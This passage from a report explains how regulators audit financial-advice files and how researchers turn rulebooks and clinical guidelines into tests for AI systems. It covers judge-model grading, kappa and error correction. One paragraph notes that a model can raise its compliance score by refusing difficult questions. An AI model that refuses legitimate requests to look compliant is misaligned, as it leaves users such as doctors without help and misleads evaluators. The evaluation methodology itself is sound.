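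The assessor then turns to the Consumer Duty, a broader set of obligations that took effect in July 2023 for products on sale. The firm has to show that the product met the client's needs at a reasonable cost, that it explained the product in terms she was likely to understand, and that it gave her enough support to decide. The assessor can answer many of these questions from the suitability stage, but also makes some new checks, such as whether a forecast of her retirement income relied entirely on past performance.

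The last check is disclosure, where timing matters as much as content. The firm should explain how it charges at or before the first meeting, and should tell the client the amount she will pay before it starts any chargeable work. A firm that charges for its written report therefore cannot wait until the report to disclose that fee.

### Why most files failed in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) also reviewed files on advice given in 2015, with a very different result. In *Financial advice* (2018), usually known as Report 562, it examined 200 files, 40 from each of five advice businesses owned by AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac. In 75% of the files, the adviser had not demonstrated compliance with the duty to act in the client's best interests. The sampling error on that figure is about 6 percentage points either way.

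The selection of files explains part of the gap. ASIC was studying conflicts of interest, so it randomly selected files only from cases where an adviser had recommended a superannuation (pension) platform from the adviser's own group to a new customer. In an earlier review, it had found that advice to buy in-house products failed more often than advice to buy other companies' products. The 75% therefore can't be applied to Australian advice in general, though the situation was not unusual, since in-house products received 91% of the money that these groups' customers put into platforms.

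ASIC also demanded more proof, passing a file only if it showed that the adviser had met the legal standard. Advisers often failed because they had not properly researched the customer's existing fund or had not based their judgements on the customer's circumstances. The FCA's 2017 review had concentrated on whether the recommended solution was suitable, and the FCA accepted that a firm with a weak process could still recommend a suitable one. ASIC failed a switch that had no demonstrated benefit to the customer, even if it did no visible harm.

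ASIC had significant concerns about the effect on the customer's finances in only 19 of the 200 files, or about 10%. In the other failures, the likely loss was smaller, there was no apparent effect, or the file held too little information to tell. The failure rate could therefore be 75% or about 10%, depending on whether the auditor counts missing proof or serious harm.

One of the serious cases involved a single 58-year-old with no debts or dependants who wanted to retire at 65. The adviser recommended new income protection insurance that raised the annual premium from $132 to $7,552, although extending the existing policy would have cost $2,658. The written reason was to protect the client's family from debt. An assessor needed only the client's basic details to see that this was wrong. The same check would catch an AI adviser that gave a stock justification to the wrong client.

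The Financial Services Council, an industry body, objected that ASIC should have consulted the client and the adviser before drawing conclusions, according to MinterEllison's *ASIC reports on how large financial institutions manage conflicts of interest*. The objection has some force, because the FCA changed many findings after hearing from firms. But Australian firms had to keep records that demonstrated compliance, as ASIC points out, so an adviser who remembers a good reason for the advice but never recorded it has still broken that rule.

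### What a mystery shopper can see

File reviewers depend on what the adviser chose to write down. An adviser who talks a nervous client into buying shares is unlikely to record the reassurances in the file. Some regulators therefore use mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report what the adviser asked and said, much like the actors in Peabody's studies of doctors.

In 2012 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, sent mystery shoppers on 231 visits to six large retail banking firms. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits, and in another 15% they did not gather enough information to know whether their advice was suitable. The combined 26% is much higher than the 7% failure rate in the FCA's file review. But the shoppers visited only one part of the market, before the UK reformed how advisers are paid, so the method may account for little of the difference.

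The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has audited advice through shadow shopping, in which real customers seek advice for their own needs and pass it on to the regulator. In its 2012 study of retirement advice, ASIC rated 39% of 64 examples as poor and only two as good, yet 86% of the customers thought they had received good advice. High user ratings would be equally weak evidence that an AI adviser's recommendations are suitable.

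Mystery shoppers cannot see the research behind a recommendation, and each visit costs far more than reading a file. They can also misremember the meeting, so a recording is more reliable. Comparing the recording with the firm's own file of the same meeting is the most revealing check, because it shows what the adviser left out.

### What an AI adviser would have to record

A transcript of every conversation would give an AI adviser's auditor much of what a mystery shopper hears, but the firm would need several other records to repeat the FCA's audit.

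An auditor needs a register of every recommendation to draw a random sample. Human advisers already struggle with this. In the 2024 review, the FCA found inaccuracies in two thirds of the files it requested from one firm, even though the firm had checked them. A chatbot makes the task harder, because a conversation can drift from explaining what a bond is to telling a client to buy one. The firm would have to decide what counts as a recommendation and log each one as it happens, whether or not the client acts on it.

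The assessor also needs to know what information the system had about the client when it gave the advice, which a transcript does not always show. In a long conversation, the software may pass the model only a summary or the latest messages, so Anna's remark that she has no other savings could appear in the transcript without reaching the model that chose her portfolio. The firm should therefore store the exact input to the model, along with the model version, the standing instructions, any retrieved documents and any changes by a human reviewer. For each of the eight areas of information, the assessor should be able to trace whether the client stated a fact or the system inferred it.

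Many of the Australian files failed because they lacked a proper comparison with the customer's existing product. A model's written explanation cannot replace that comparison, so the firm would have to keep the comparison itself, with the charges, guarantees and insurance quotes for both products and the date of each figure.

The log must show what the client saw and when, including the charges and risk warnings. If the client turns down a cautious portfolio and asks for shares, the log should also contain the original recommendation, the warning they received and their reply in their own words.

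## Turning a rulebook into statements that can be tested

A complete log records what an AI system recommended, but an auditor also needs something precise to compare it with. RAND's physicians turned guidelines into indicators, and the FCA turned its suitability rules into the questions on its spreadsheet. To test an AI system, someone has to turn the guideline into statements that each contain a single obligation, worded so that a checker can see whether one output meets or breaks it.

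Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe the Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite, a method for turning any published rulebook into statements that can be tested. They applied it to eleven documents, including US and EU rules on investment advice, and counted the obligations lost at each step. Most obligations in the investment rules never reached the test.

### Choosing the edition

The first step is to choose which edition of the rulebook to test against, because a recommendation can be dropped from one year to the next. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the 2025 edition dropped the drug after it lost its US approval for that cancer.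 A model that suggests the drug would pass a test built on the 2024 edition but fail one built on the 2025 edition.

This mistake is easy to make with large collections of guidelines. Tan and colleagues left out documents that publishers had labelled as archived but kept those with no status label, so their benchmark may still contain some superseded advice. A model could then lose marks for following the newest edition.

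Recommendations that have changed make good test cases. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) pairs old and new recommendations on the same clinical question and stores both original passages with a summary of the change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) asks each question in three ways, supplying the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. The version with neither shows what the model learned in training, while the version with only the old text resembles a product that has retrieved an outdated guideline. Supplying the new text doesn't guarantee a current answer. A model may still answer from its training, or follow a flawed passage too readily, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*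 (2026) points out.

### Extracting each obligation with its conditions

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a pipeline in which a language model fills in a fixed record for every obligation it finds. The record covers who must act, what they must do, the conditions and exceptions, the severity, and the evidence that would reveal a violation. It also points back to the source passage. A similar record for NICE's colon cancer recommendation might look like this:

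| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | NICE colorectal cancer guideline, with its date, the recommendation number and the exact wording |
| Condition | Stage 3 colon cancer, after surgery |
| Action | Offer CAPOX for 3 months |
| Exception | If CAPOX does not suit the patient: FOLFOX for 3 to 6 months, or a single drug for 6 months |
| Strength | "Offer", so strong |
| Evidence needed | The system's answer, and the patient's fitness, other illnesses and preferences |

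The main reason to use a model for this is to save time. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator takes five to eight minutes per obligation. At that rate, the 1,003 obligations in Rhodes and Singer's documents would take roughly 84 to 134 hours.

The amount of text the model is given at once affects what it extracts. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, overlapping groups of sentences and whole paragraphs. They settled on paragraphs because single sentences often lost a qualifier from the previous sentence and overlapping groups produced duplicates. Even a paragraph can leave out necessary context. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) had models convert drug recommendations into logical rules, and an expert found 80.1% of 565 rules exactly right. Lost context caused 63 of the 111 errors.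 For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could lose the condition that the patient has type 2 diabetes, and would then apply to everyone.

The model also has to distinguish recommendations from other advice. When clinicians and medical students checked 1,160 of Tan and colleagues' extractions, they found the recommendation at least partly correct in about 97% of cases. In one error, the model extracted a sentence on long-term rehabilitation from the "Committee comments" section of a NICE document on nerve transfer surgery. Strength was the least reliable field, fully correct in 94.5% of cases. These figures don't cover recommendations that the model missed. The researchers cut off the end of any document too long for the model to read, so some recommendations must be missing from the tests.

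AI companies write their specifications mostly in "should", while regulators write in "shall" and "must", so a filter that kept only strict wording would delete most of a specification. To guard against this bias, Rhodes and Singer chose the filter for each document by its genre. They did this before looking at any output, which prevented them from adjusting the filter until they liked the number of rules.

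### Which rules a single answer can break

Rhodes and Singer next asked whether an AI assistant could comply with or violate each obligation in a single response or tool call (a request that the assistant sends to other software). Three language models from different companies answered a questionnaire about each obligation. A majority voted yes on 489 of the 1,003 obligations, and all three voted yes on 309.

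The share that passed depended heavily on the kind of document and was highest for OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications for how their models should behave. One domain expert then judged 60 of the obligations without knowing the panel's votes.

| Document type | Obligations | Passed the vote | Accepted items the expert agreed with | Rejected items the expert would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
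| AI vendors' specifications | 572 | 68.0% | 17 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Conduct regulation | 181 | 25.4% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 163 | 16.0% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| All eleven documents | 1,003 | 48.8% | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Regulation scores low because most of it binds the firm. For example, no chatbot answer can meet or violate a broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest to maintain written policies. The same is true of some rules about what a chatbot says. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure happens in a conversation, but the provider's duty is to design the system. Rhodes and Singer predicted that 60% to 90% of the obligations in Article 50 would pass, but only 39.3% did.

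The expert's verdicts suggest that the real gap is wider. The panel rejected many vendor rules that do bind a model, often because the vendor had phrased them as descriptions of how the assistant behaves. It also accepted some regulatory duties that don't bind a model. Correcting for both errors raises the share to 82.0% for vendors' specifications and lowers it to 8.0% for analytical guidance. These corrections rest on one person's judgement of a few items, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact figures.

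Rhodes and Singer infer that an organisation will find more usable material in a vendor's specification than in the regulation that covers the same conduct. That is true for this kind of test, but an investment firm still has to obey the regulation. Only 46 obligations from conduct regulation reached the final test, and the four models that took the whole test scored lower on them than on vendors' specifications. A firm has to check the other 135 obligations another way, such as by reviewing its files and policies. The corpus contained no clinical guidelines or engineering codes, so the percentages can't be applied to them.

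Datla and colleagues found a similar limit in five documents on privacy and AI governance. They judged 58.8% of 427 rules testable, but could test only 50 from a system's inputs and outputs. The rest needed other evidence, such as logs, settings or stored data, because a final response cannot show, for example, whether a system checked its authorisation first (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Goodhart's Law*).

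### What happens when a qualifier goes missing

The same expert compared the 56 extracted rules that had a source passage with those passages and found that 53 stated the obligation faithfully, but some of these omitted a qualifying clause. One kept a prohibition but dropped the exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a worse harm. Another covered how the model should handle instructions from other AI agents but left out that it need not follow them.

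A model that correctly uses an exemption can therefore fail the test. Rhodes and Singer conclude that their method can overstate violations but never understate them. That is true when the extracted rule omits an exemption, but omitting a requirement causes violations to be understated. If the extracted version of the stage II colon cancer recommendation left out the discussion of benefits and harms, an answer that gave only a duration would pass. Reviewers should check for both kinds of omission, and it helps to show the grader the original passage beside the extracted rule, as Rhodes and Singer did.

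### Severity and the score

Some violations matter more than others. Rhodes and Singer take severity from the verb in the source. "Must", "shall" and "may not" make a rule hard, with a weight of 5. "Should" makes it soft, with a weight of 1.5, and unclear wording also counts as soft. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs) marks each answer as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1). Averaging a rule's marks gives its violation level, v, and the overall score is

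score = 1 − Σ(w × v) / Σw

where w is the rule's weight and the sums run over all the rules.

Suppose a system faces one hard rule and two soft ones, with four test cases for each. It breaks the hard rule once in four, so v is 0.25. It never breaks one soft rule (v = 0) and always breaks the other (v = 1). The weighted violations are 5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.75, and the weights add up to 8, so the score is 1 − 2.75/8, or 0.656. With equal weights the score would be lower, at 1 − 1.25/3, or 0.583, because the system's worst failure is on a soft rule, which would then count as much as the hard one.

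The models kept the same order at every weight ratio the researchers tried between 1 to 1 and 7 to 1. Using other judge models changed the scores but barely changed the order.

A single score can still hide serious failures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.669 on OpenAI's own specification. It violated the hard rules in 36.2% of test cases, and it broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. If a deployer has a few rules that a system must never break, the share of rules broken at least once is more useful than the average score.

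The verb in a medical recommendation is also a poor guide to the harm a mistake could cause. NICE's "offer" and "consider" fit neither of Rhodes and Singer's classes, and a strong recommendation can concern a minor matter. Tan and colleagues instead had a model pick out recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could reasonably cause severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours to days. The model selected 6,632 of the 32,155 recommendations. This selection is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it depends on the model's clinical judgement, and the clinicians' validation did not cover it.

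### Writing the test cases

A test case must contain the facts that trigger the rule, but not the answer. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 55 decision trees published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centres. A language model listed every route through each tree, and people checked them. Other models then wrote a patient description to fit each route, and the tree's possible end points became the multiple-choice answers. After filtering for quality, 7,747 of 16,000 questions remained.

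The filtering did not remove every flaw. In the example printed by Li and colleagues, the patient's team plans to give six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The question is which consolidation therapy would be appropriate, and the correct answer is arsenic trioxide, so a model could get this right without knowing the guideline. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting off each conversation just before the simulated clinician applied the recommendation and asking the model to write the next reply.

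*Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) applies two standard software-testing methods for choosing cases to financial rules. Equivalence partitioning divides cases into groups that the rule treats alike and takes examples from each. Boundary value analysis adds cases at and around each threshold. If a guideline recommends a heart failure drug when the heart ejects less than 40% of its blood, the tester would include patients at 39%, 40% and 41%. Testing only obvious cases, such as 20% and 60%, could fail to reveal that a model uses the wrong cut-off.

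### Four levels of pressure

Rhodes and Singer wrote four cases for each rule and gave every model the same set. The first case is a direct request, the second places the issue inside a longer scenario, the third tests the edge of the rule, and the fourth pushes the model to break it.

The rule that an adviser must find out how much a client can afford to lose can be tested at four levels. At the lowest, a client named Anna Reid asks how to invest £80,000. At the next, she asks this during a long discussion of her retirement plans. In the boundary case, she mentions "some savings" but gives no amount. At the highest level, she says that she is in a hurry, that her last adviser never asked such questions, and that she wants a portfolio now.

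The loss is the score at the lowest level of pressure minus the score at the highest. GPT-4o lost 0.213. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored slightly higher at the highest level than at the lowest, by 0.007 and 0.029. Haiku complied at all four levels for 59.2% of the rules, and GPT-4o for 28.0%. Each rule has one case per level, so the loss for a single rule could come from how its cases are worded. The average over hundreds of rules is more reliable.

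Rhodes and Singer leave refusals out of the score, so a model can raise its score by avoiding difficult questions. The effect was small on OpenAI's specification, where counting every refusal as a violation lowered the scores of the three models they report by at most 2.9 points out of 100. But an assistant that won't say which chemotherapy a guideline recommends has failed the doctor, so a clinical test should report how often the model refuses.

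### Vague terms

Some obligations can't be tested as written because nobody can say exactly what would violate them. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives a useful standard for converting them into a condition and an action. The tester must be able to check the condition from the task itself, which rules out "The text is biased." The action must state what to do rather than name a goal, which rules out "Make the text neutral."

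Making a vague rule precise usually narrows it. MiFID II, for example, requires firms to obtain the "necessary" information about a client's ability to bear losses. A tester might turn this into "if the client has not mentioned other savings, the system asks about them before recommending a portfolio". Anyone can check that, but a system could pass and still miss the client's debts. The tester therefore has to write several statements, keep the original wording beside them, and ask someone who knows the rule whether they cover enough of it. If the statements can't cover enough, as with a requirement that a floor remain "serviceable", it is more honest to leave the clause to an expert than to invent a number.

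Words such as "may", "should" and "shall" need the same care. Datla and colleagues report that their pipeline sometimes failed to distinguish between them, and some of Xie and Du's rules replaced "should be considered" with "recommend".

### Flowcharts and tables

Many guidelines put their most important logic in diagrams. Tan and colleagues converted PDF files to plain text, which can keep the words in a flowchart's boxes but lose the arrows between them. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on an NCCN prostate cancer guideline in which human reviewers had identified 32 boxes and 56 links. An earlier automated method found 25 of the boxes but only 9 of the links. A test writer using its output would know the treatments but not which patients should get them.

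Kilic and colleagues' own method reads page images as well as text, works through the guideline in sections and then joins the results. It found 49 of the 56 links in the reviewers' version but produced 71 in all, so 22 did not match. Each of those 22 could become a test case with a wrong answer. The result comes from a single guideline.

Simple construction rules make such errors easier to find. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) requires each decision point to test only one observable fact about the patient and to be linked to its source text. *CPGPrompt* (2026) checked every tree by hand and found that its model handled time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a set number of weeks, less precisely than other criteria.

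### Rules that conflict

An answer can follow one guideline and break another. Xie and Du studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. They hand-corrected the rules extracted from the guidelines, then used a program called a solver to check whether any patient could meet the conditions of two rules that demand opposite actions.

It found 37 pairs of rules that contradicted each other for exactly the same patients. For example, one rule called for continuing the drug in patients on dialysis, and another called for stopping it. In another 115 pairs, a general rule clashed with a more specific one. The largest group, 2,442 pairs, clashed only for patients with two conditions at once. For example, one rule recommended the drug for diabetes with kidney disease, while another forbade it in patients with symptoms of low blood pressure.

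Most of these pairs are probably not real disagreements between experts. A doctor would usually follow the contraindication, and a single contraindication can conflict with many recommendations, which inflates the count. But a test that scores each rule separately would fail the model on one rule whichever answer it gave. The tester should ask clinicians which rule takes priority and record their decision, or leave out patients to whom both rules apply. When two guidelines directly contradict each other, the tester has to state which one the test uses.

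A language model asked to find conflicts between rules may miss most of them. On a checked set of rule pairs, GPT-5 found fewer than 19% of the conflicts, while Xie and Du's combination of models and a solver found about 90%. Newer models may do better.

### Errors in the guideline itself

Guidelines sometimes contain errors themselves. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, describes an audit of 28 cancer guidelines that German-speaking medical societies had updated in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, an OpenAI model reviewed the list, and doctors checked what remained. The median was 16.5 errors of language or form per guideline, mostly grammar mistakes and misspelt medical terms.

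The models also found substantive errors in most of the guidelines. One gave a wrong formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The error could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk. Others defined the thresholds for cancer stages imprecisely, and one still called a treatment "off-label" after regulators had approved that use. None of the errors posed an immediate danger to life.

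If the tester copies the wrong formula into the answer key, a model that calculates the score correctly will fail. The tester should report the error to the guideline's publisher, withdraw or correct the affected cases, and record the change so that others can reproduce the result. An audit like May's costs less than $0.50 and takes 10 to 15 minutes of a doctor's time per guideline. But the doctors checked only what the models had flagged and did not search for errors the models had missed, so a tester should still verify every formula and threshold by hand.

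## Grading outputs and measuring the grader's error

Suppose a tester asks a model about a fit patient who has just had surgery for stage 3 colon cancer. The model recommends CAPOX for 3 months, as NICE does. But it gives the wrong reason, having misread the pathology report as stage 2. It also fails to ask about nerve damage and suggests an extra drug that interacts dangerously with capecitabine. Some grading methods would still give the answer full marks because the main treatment is right.

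### Four ways to grade an answer

Multiple choice takes the least work to grade, and MedGUIDE used it for its cancer questions. Software compares the chosen option with the answer key, so the only grading errors are errors in the key. But the model in the example would score full marks, because it only has to pick a treatment. It can't leave out a question or add a drug, and its choice doesn't show how it read the pathology report. A model that guessed among four options would also be right a quarter of the time.

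An expert who reads the whole answer can catch all three faults, but experts are expensive and don't always agree. For *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) paid 13 oncologists to read the notes of 121 lung cancer patients and work out which treatment the guidelines recommended for each. Each patient took 46.5 minutes on average, which cost almost $390 at $500 an hour. Two oncologists worked independently on 11 of the patients and chose the same treatment for only 7. Grading a finished answer is probably quicker than writing the answer key, but the same disagreements would come up.

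Unell and colleagues also checked for wrong reasons by scoring whether the model's final treatment matched the oncologist's and, separately, how much its path through the guideline's decision tree overlapped with the oncologist's. The best of the 2025 models they tested matched the treatment for 36% of patients, with an average path overlap of just under 0.5. A tester has to compare the two scores for each patient to find right answers with wrong reasons, because the averages don't show which patients had the wrong path. The path the model writes down may not be how it reached its answer, so it is still worth changing a fact in the case and running it again.

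A weighted checklist divides the ideal answer into items and gives each a number of points. If naming CAPOX is worth 5 points, the duration 3 and the question about nerve damage 2, the example scores 8 out of 10. It loses 2 points for omitting the question but none for the dangerous drug, unless the tester anticipated that drug and gave it negative points. Adding up points also lets a model make up for a serious omission with several minor items. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking that a conversation meets every required clinical obligation, in the right order, with evidence that clinicians can review. That suits tasks such as taking a patient's history, where a late question may be no use.

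In most large studies, a judge model receives the tested model's answer and a reference answer containing the expected recommendation, and decides whether they match. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for their benchmark, CPGBench. It had to check only whether the answer included the expected recommendation, so it would pass the example despite the extra drug. It could also accept too loose a match. One guideline recommends the drug tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye, but the judge passed an answer that mentioned immunotherapy and not the drug.

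A tester can fix some of this by asking the judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one: whether the answer includes the expected action, whether anything else in it contradicts the guideline or endangers the patient, whether the model asked for the facts it needed, and whether it correctly interpreted the facts it had. The judge's answers to each question need a separate check against experts' answers, because a judge that is good at finding an expected drug may be poor at noticing a dangerous one.

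### How to measure agreement with experts

The usual way to check a judge is to have experts grade a sample of the same answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge model both grade 200 answers.

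| | Expert: violation | Expert: conforms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Judge: conforms | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The expert and the judge agree on 189 of 200 answers, or 94.5%. The expert marks 10% of answers as violations and the judge marks 13.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark 1.35% of answers as violations (0.10 × 0.135) and 77.85% as conforming (0.90 × 0.865). Chance agreement is therefore 79.2%, and kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or 0.74.

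Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If half of the 200 answers were violations and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, kappa would be 0.85. In an extreme case from Tan and colleagues, two groups of human raters gave identical scores to 97% of conversations, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation received the top score. A tester should therefore publish the whole table.

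The table also gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are more useful than kappa for correcting a score. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, here 18 out of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of conforming answers that it passes, here 171 out of 180, or 0.95.

### What the agreement figures leave out

Tan and colleagues had 56 clinicians help validate their benchmark, and had clinicians and postgraduate medical students check the judge's scores. Kappa between the judge and these human graders was 0.84 for identifying a recommendation in a conversation, 0.70 for following it and 0.62 for naming the guideline it came from, which is substantial to very good agreement by the usual conventions. Two groups of humans scored 0.81 against each other on whether answers followed the recommendation, so on that measure the judge agreed with people slightly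 less than they agreed with each other.

But the clinicians could give half marks, while the judge could only pass or fail an answer. The kappas cover only the answers that the clinicians scored 0 or 1. On whether the model followed the recommendation, the clinicians gave half marks to about 44% of answers, of which the judge failed 57% and passed 43%. The judge agreed well with the clinicians on clear cases, but they thought neither verdict was quite right for the rest. Reporting partly conforming answers separately would be more informative.

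Finding a violation in a long conversation is harder than matching one answer to one recommendation. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this task with 318 simulated customer-service conversations in healthcare, insurance and airlines. One model played the customer and another played the agent, and the researchers changed some of the agent's instructions so that it would break the real guidelines. They therefore knew which turns contained violations, 3.7 per conversation on average. Each judge received the correct guidelines and had to say, for every agent turn, which guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it.

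| Judge | Violations flagged | Compliant turns graded correctly | Whole conversations graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Small model trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three industries. The last column is low partly because one wrong grade makes the whole conversation count as wrong. A judge with a 95% chance of grading each turn correctly would get ten turns in a row right only about 60% of the time. The middle column is stricter than specificity, since a judge that correctly passed a turn but named the wrong guideline got no credit. The small model had 8 billion parameters, but after training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations it beat GPT-5 at flagging violations in all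 three industries. A deployer with one rulebook may therefore do better with a specialised judge than with a larger general one.

Yang and colleagues read 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and found that in 70% of them it had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. It also accepted near substitutes for what a guideline required, such as an agent who kept talking to a customer instead of transferring the call to a person. On compliant turns it was sometimes too strict. In one case it reported a violation because the agent promised to send a link to "this call channel" instead of "your selected contact channel", the guideline's wording.

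These results probably understate how well the judges would detect ordinary violations, because the researchers preferred violations that another judge model had missed. The conversations are about things like refunds and insurance claims, so they don't show how well a judge would detect a clinical error. The results still show that a judge can be reliable on compliant turns and miss a fifth of the violations, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal if violations were rare.

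### Changing the judge

Without expert labels, a tester can still check how much a result depends on the judge by regrading the same answers with a different judge. Rhodes and Singer did this in their test of rulebook compliance. Their main judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then had a Google model regrade 1,732 of the stored answers and an OpenAI model regrade 940.

The three judges ranked the seven tested models almost identically. The Google and OpenAI judges ordered all 21 pairs of models the same way, and the Anthropic judge differed from them on only one pair, whose scores were 0.02 apart. The judges agreed much less on the scores themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Google judge's scores averaged 0.037 higher than the Anthropic judge's, and the OpenAI judge's averaged 0.098 lower. The score of one small model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 depending on the judge. Rhodes and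 Singer had decided in advance that a model's score should vary by less than 0.05 between judges, and most models failed that test.

Suppose a regulator required models to break the hard rules in no more than 30% of test cases. On the regraded answers, GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's own specification was 35.0% with the main judge and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two, so it would pass or fail depending on who supplied the judge. A test like this can be accurate enough to rank systems before it is accurate enough to decide whether they pass.

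The ranking held for models whose scores were mostly well apart, but it may not hold for a buyer choosing between two similar products. The judges also agreed less about weaker models, probably because those models give more borderline answers. The judges gave the same verdict on 84% of answers from the Claude models but only 64% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Correcting a violation rate for the judge's mistakes

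A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the violation rate estimated from the judge's grades. Since 1978, epidemiologists have used a formula by Rogan and Gladen to make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to judge models.

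The judge flags some real violations and, by mistake, some conforming answers:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge from the earlier table flags 10% of a new batch of answers. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, so the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.85, which is 5.9%. A batch of 1,000 would contain about 59 violations, and the judge would flag 53 of them along with 47 conforming answers.

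With this judge, the raw violation rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%. The judge's errors therefore make the gap between good and bad systems look smaller than it is.

The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are only estimates. With Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 1.2% to 10.4% if the judge has graded 1,000 new answers and the expert has labelled the 200 in the table. Having the judge grade a million new answers would narrow the interval only to between 1.6% and 9.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the expert's sample, especially the 180 conforming answers used to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then using the expert's remaining time to label whichever kind of answer would narrow the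 interval most.

A pass mark should account for the judge's errors using the same arithmetic. If a regulator allows violations in 5% of answers, this judge would flag 9.25% of the answers from a system exactly at the limit, and 5% from a system that never broke a rule. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets the pass threshold from the judge's measured error rates and adds a margin for the small number of expert labels, to control the risk of certifying a system that should fail.

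### Why the correction fails when violations are rare

A hospital would want a system that rarely violates guidelines, but the rarer violations are, the less it can learn from correcting for the grader's error. This table uses the same grader throughout.

| True violation rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
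| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

A system with a true violation rate of 1% breaks the guideline ten times as often as one with a rate of 0.1%, but the violation rates the judge reports for them differ by less than one percentage point. A small error in the estimated specificity can shift the corrected rate by more than that. For example, if the true violation rate is 1% and the tester estimates specificity at 0.94 when it is actually 0.95, the corrected rate comes out slightly below zero. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes expert labels for about 1,800 conforming answers.

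Testers often have few labels for measuring a grader's error. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers made a similar point, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The estimates of the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) came from only 164 pairs. For specificity, the model got three of 94 pairs wrong, so the true rate of false matches could be from about 1% to 9%.

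The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the ones the expert labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this assumption can fail when a tester compares two models. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often scores 0, which makes the correction impossible. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model but only 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same estimate of the judge's error for both models produced a confident result that put the wrong model ahead.

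In the same paper's simulations, a corrected comparison was sometimes further from the truth than the raw one. A tester should therefore have experts label some answers from every model being compared and, by the same reasoning, do so again after a major update. If the judge's error rates differ clearly between models, each model needs its own correction.

For rare and serious violations, it is better to use the judge to select answers for expert review than to estimate the violation rate. An expert can read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of what it passes, since it may have missed the worst violations. At a true rate of 1%, the expert would read about 59 flagged answers in every 1,000 to find 9 violations, which is manageable.

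### Judges that favour their own family

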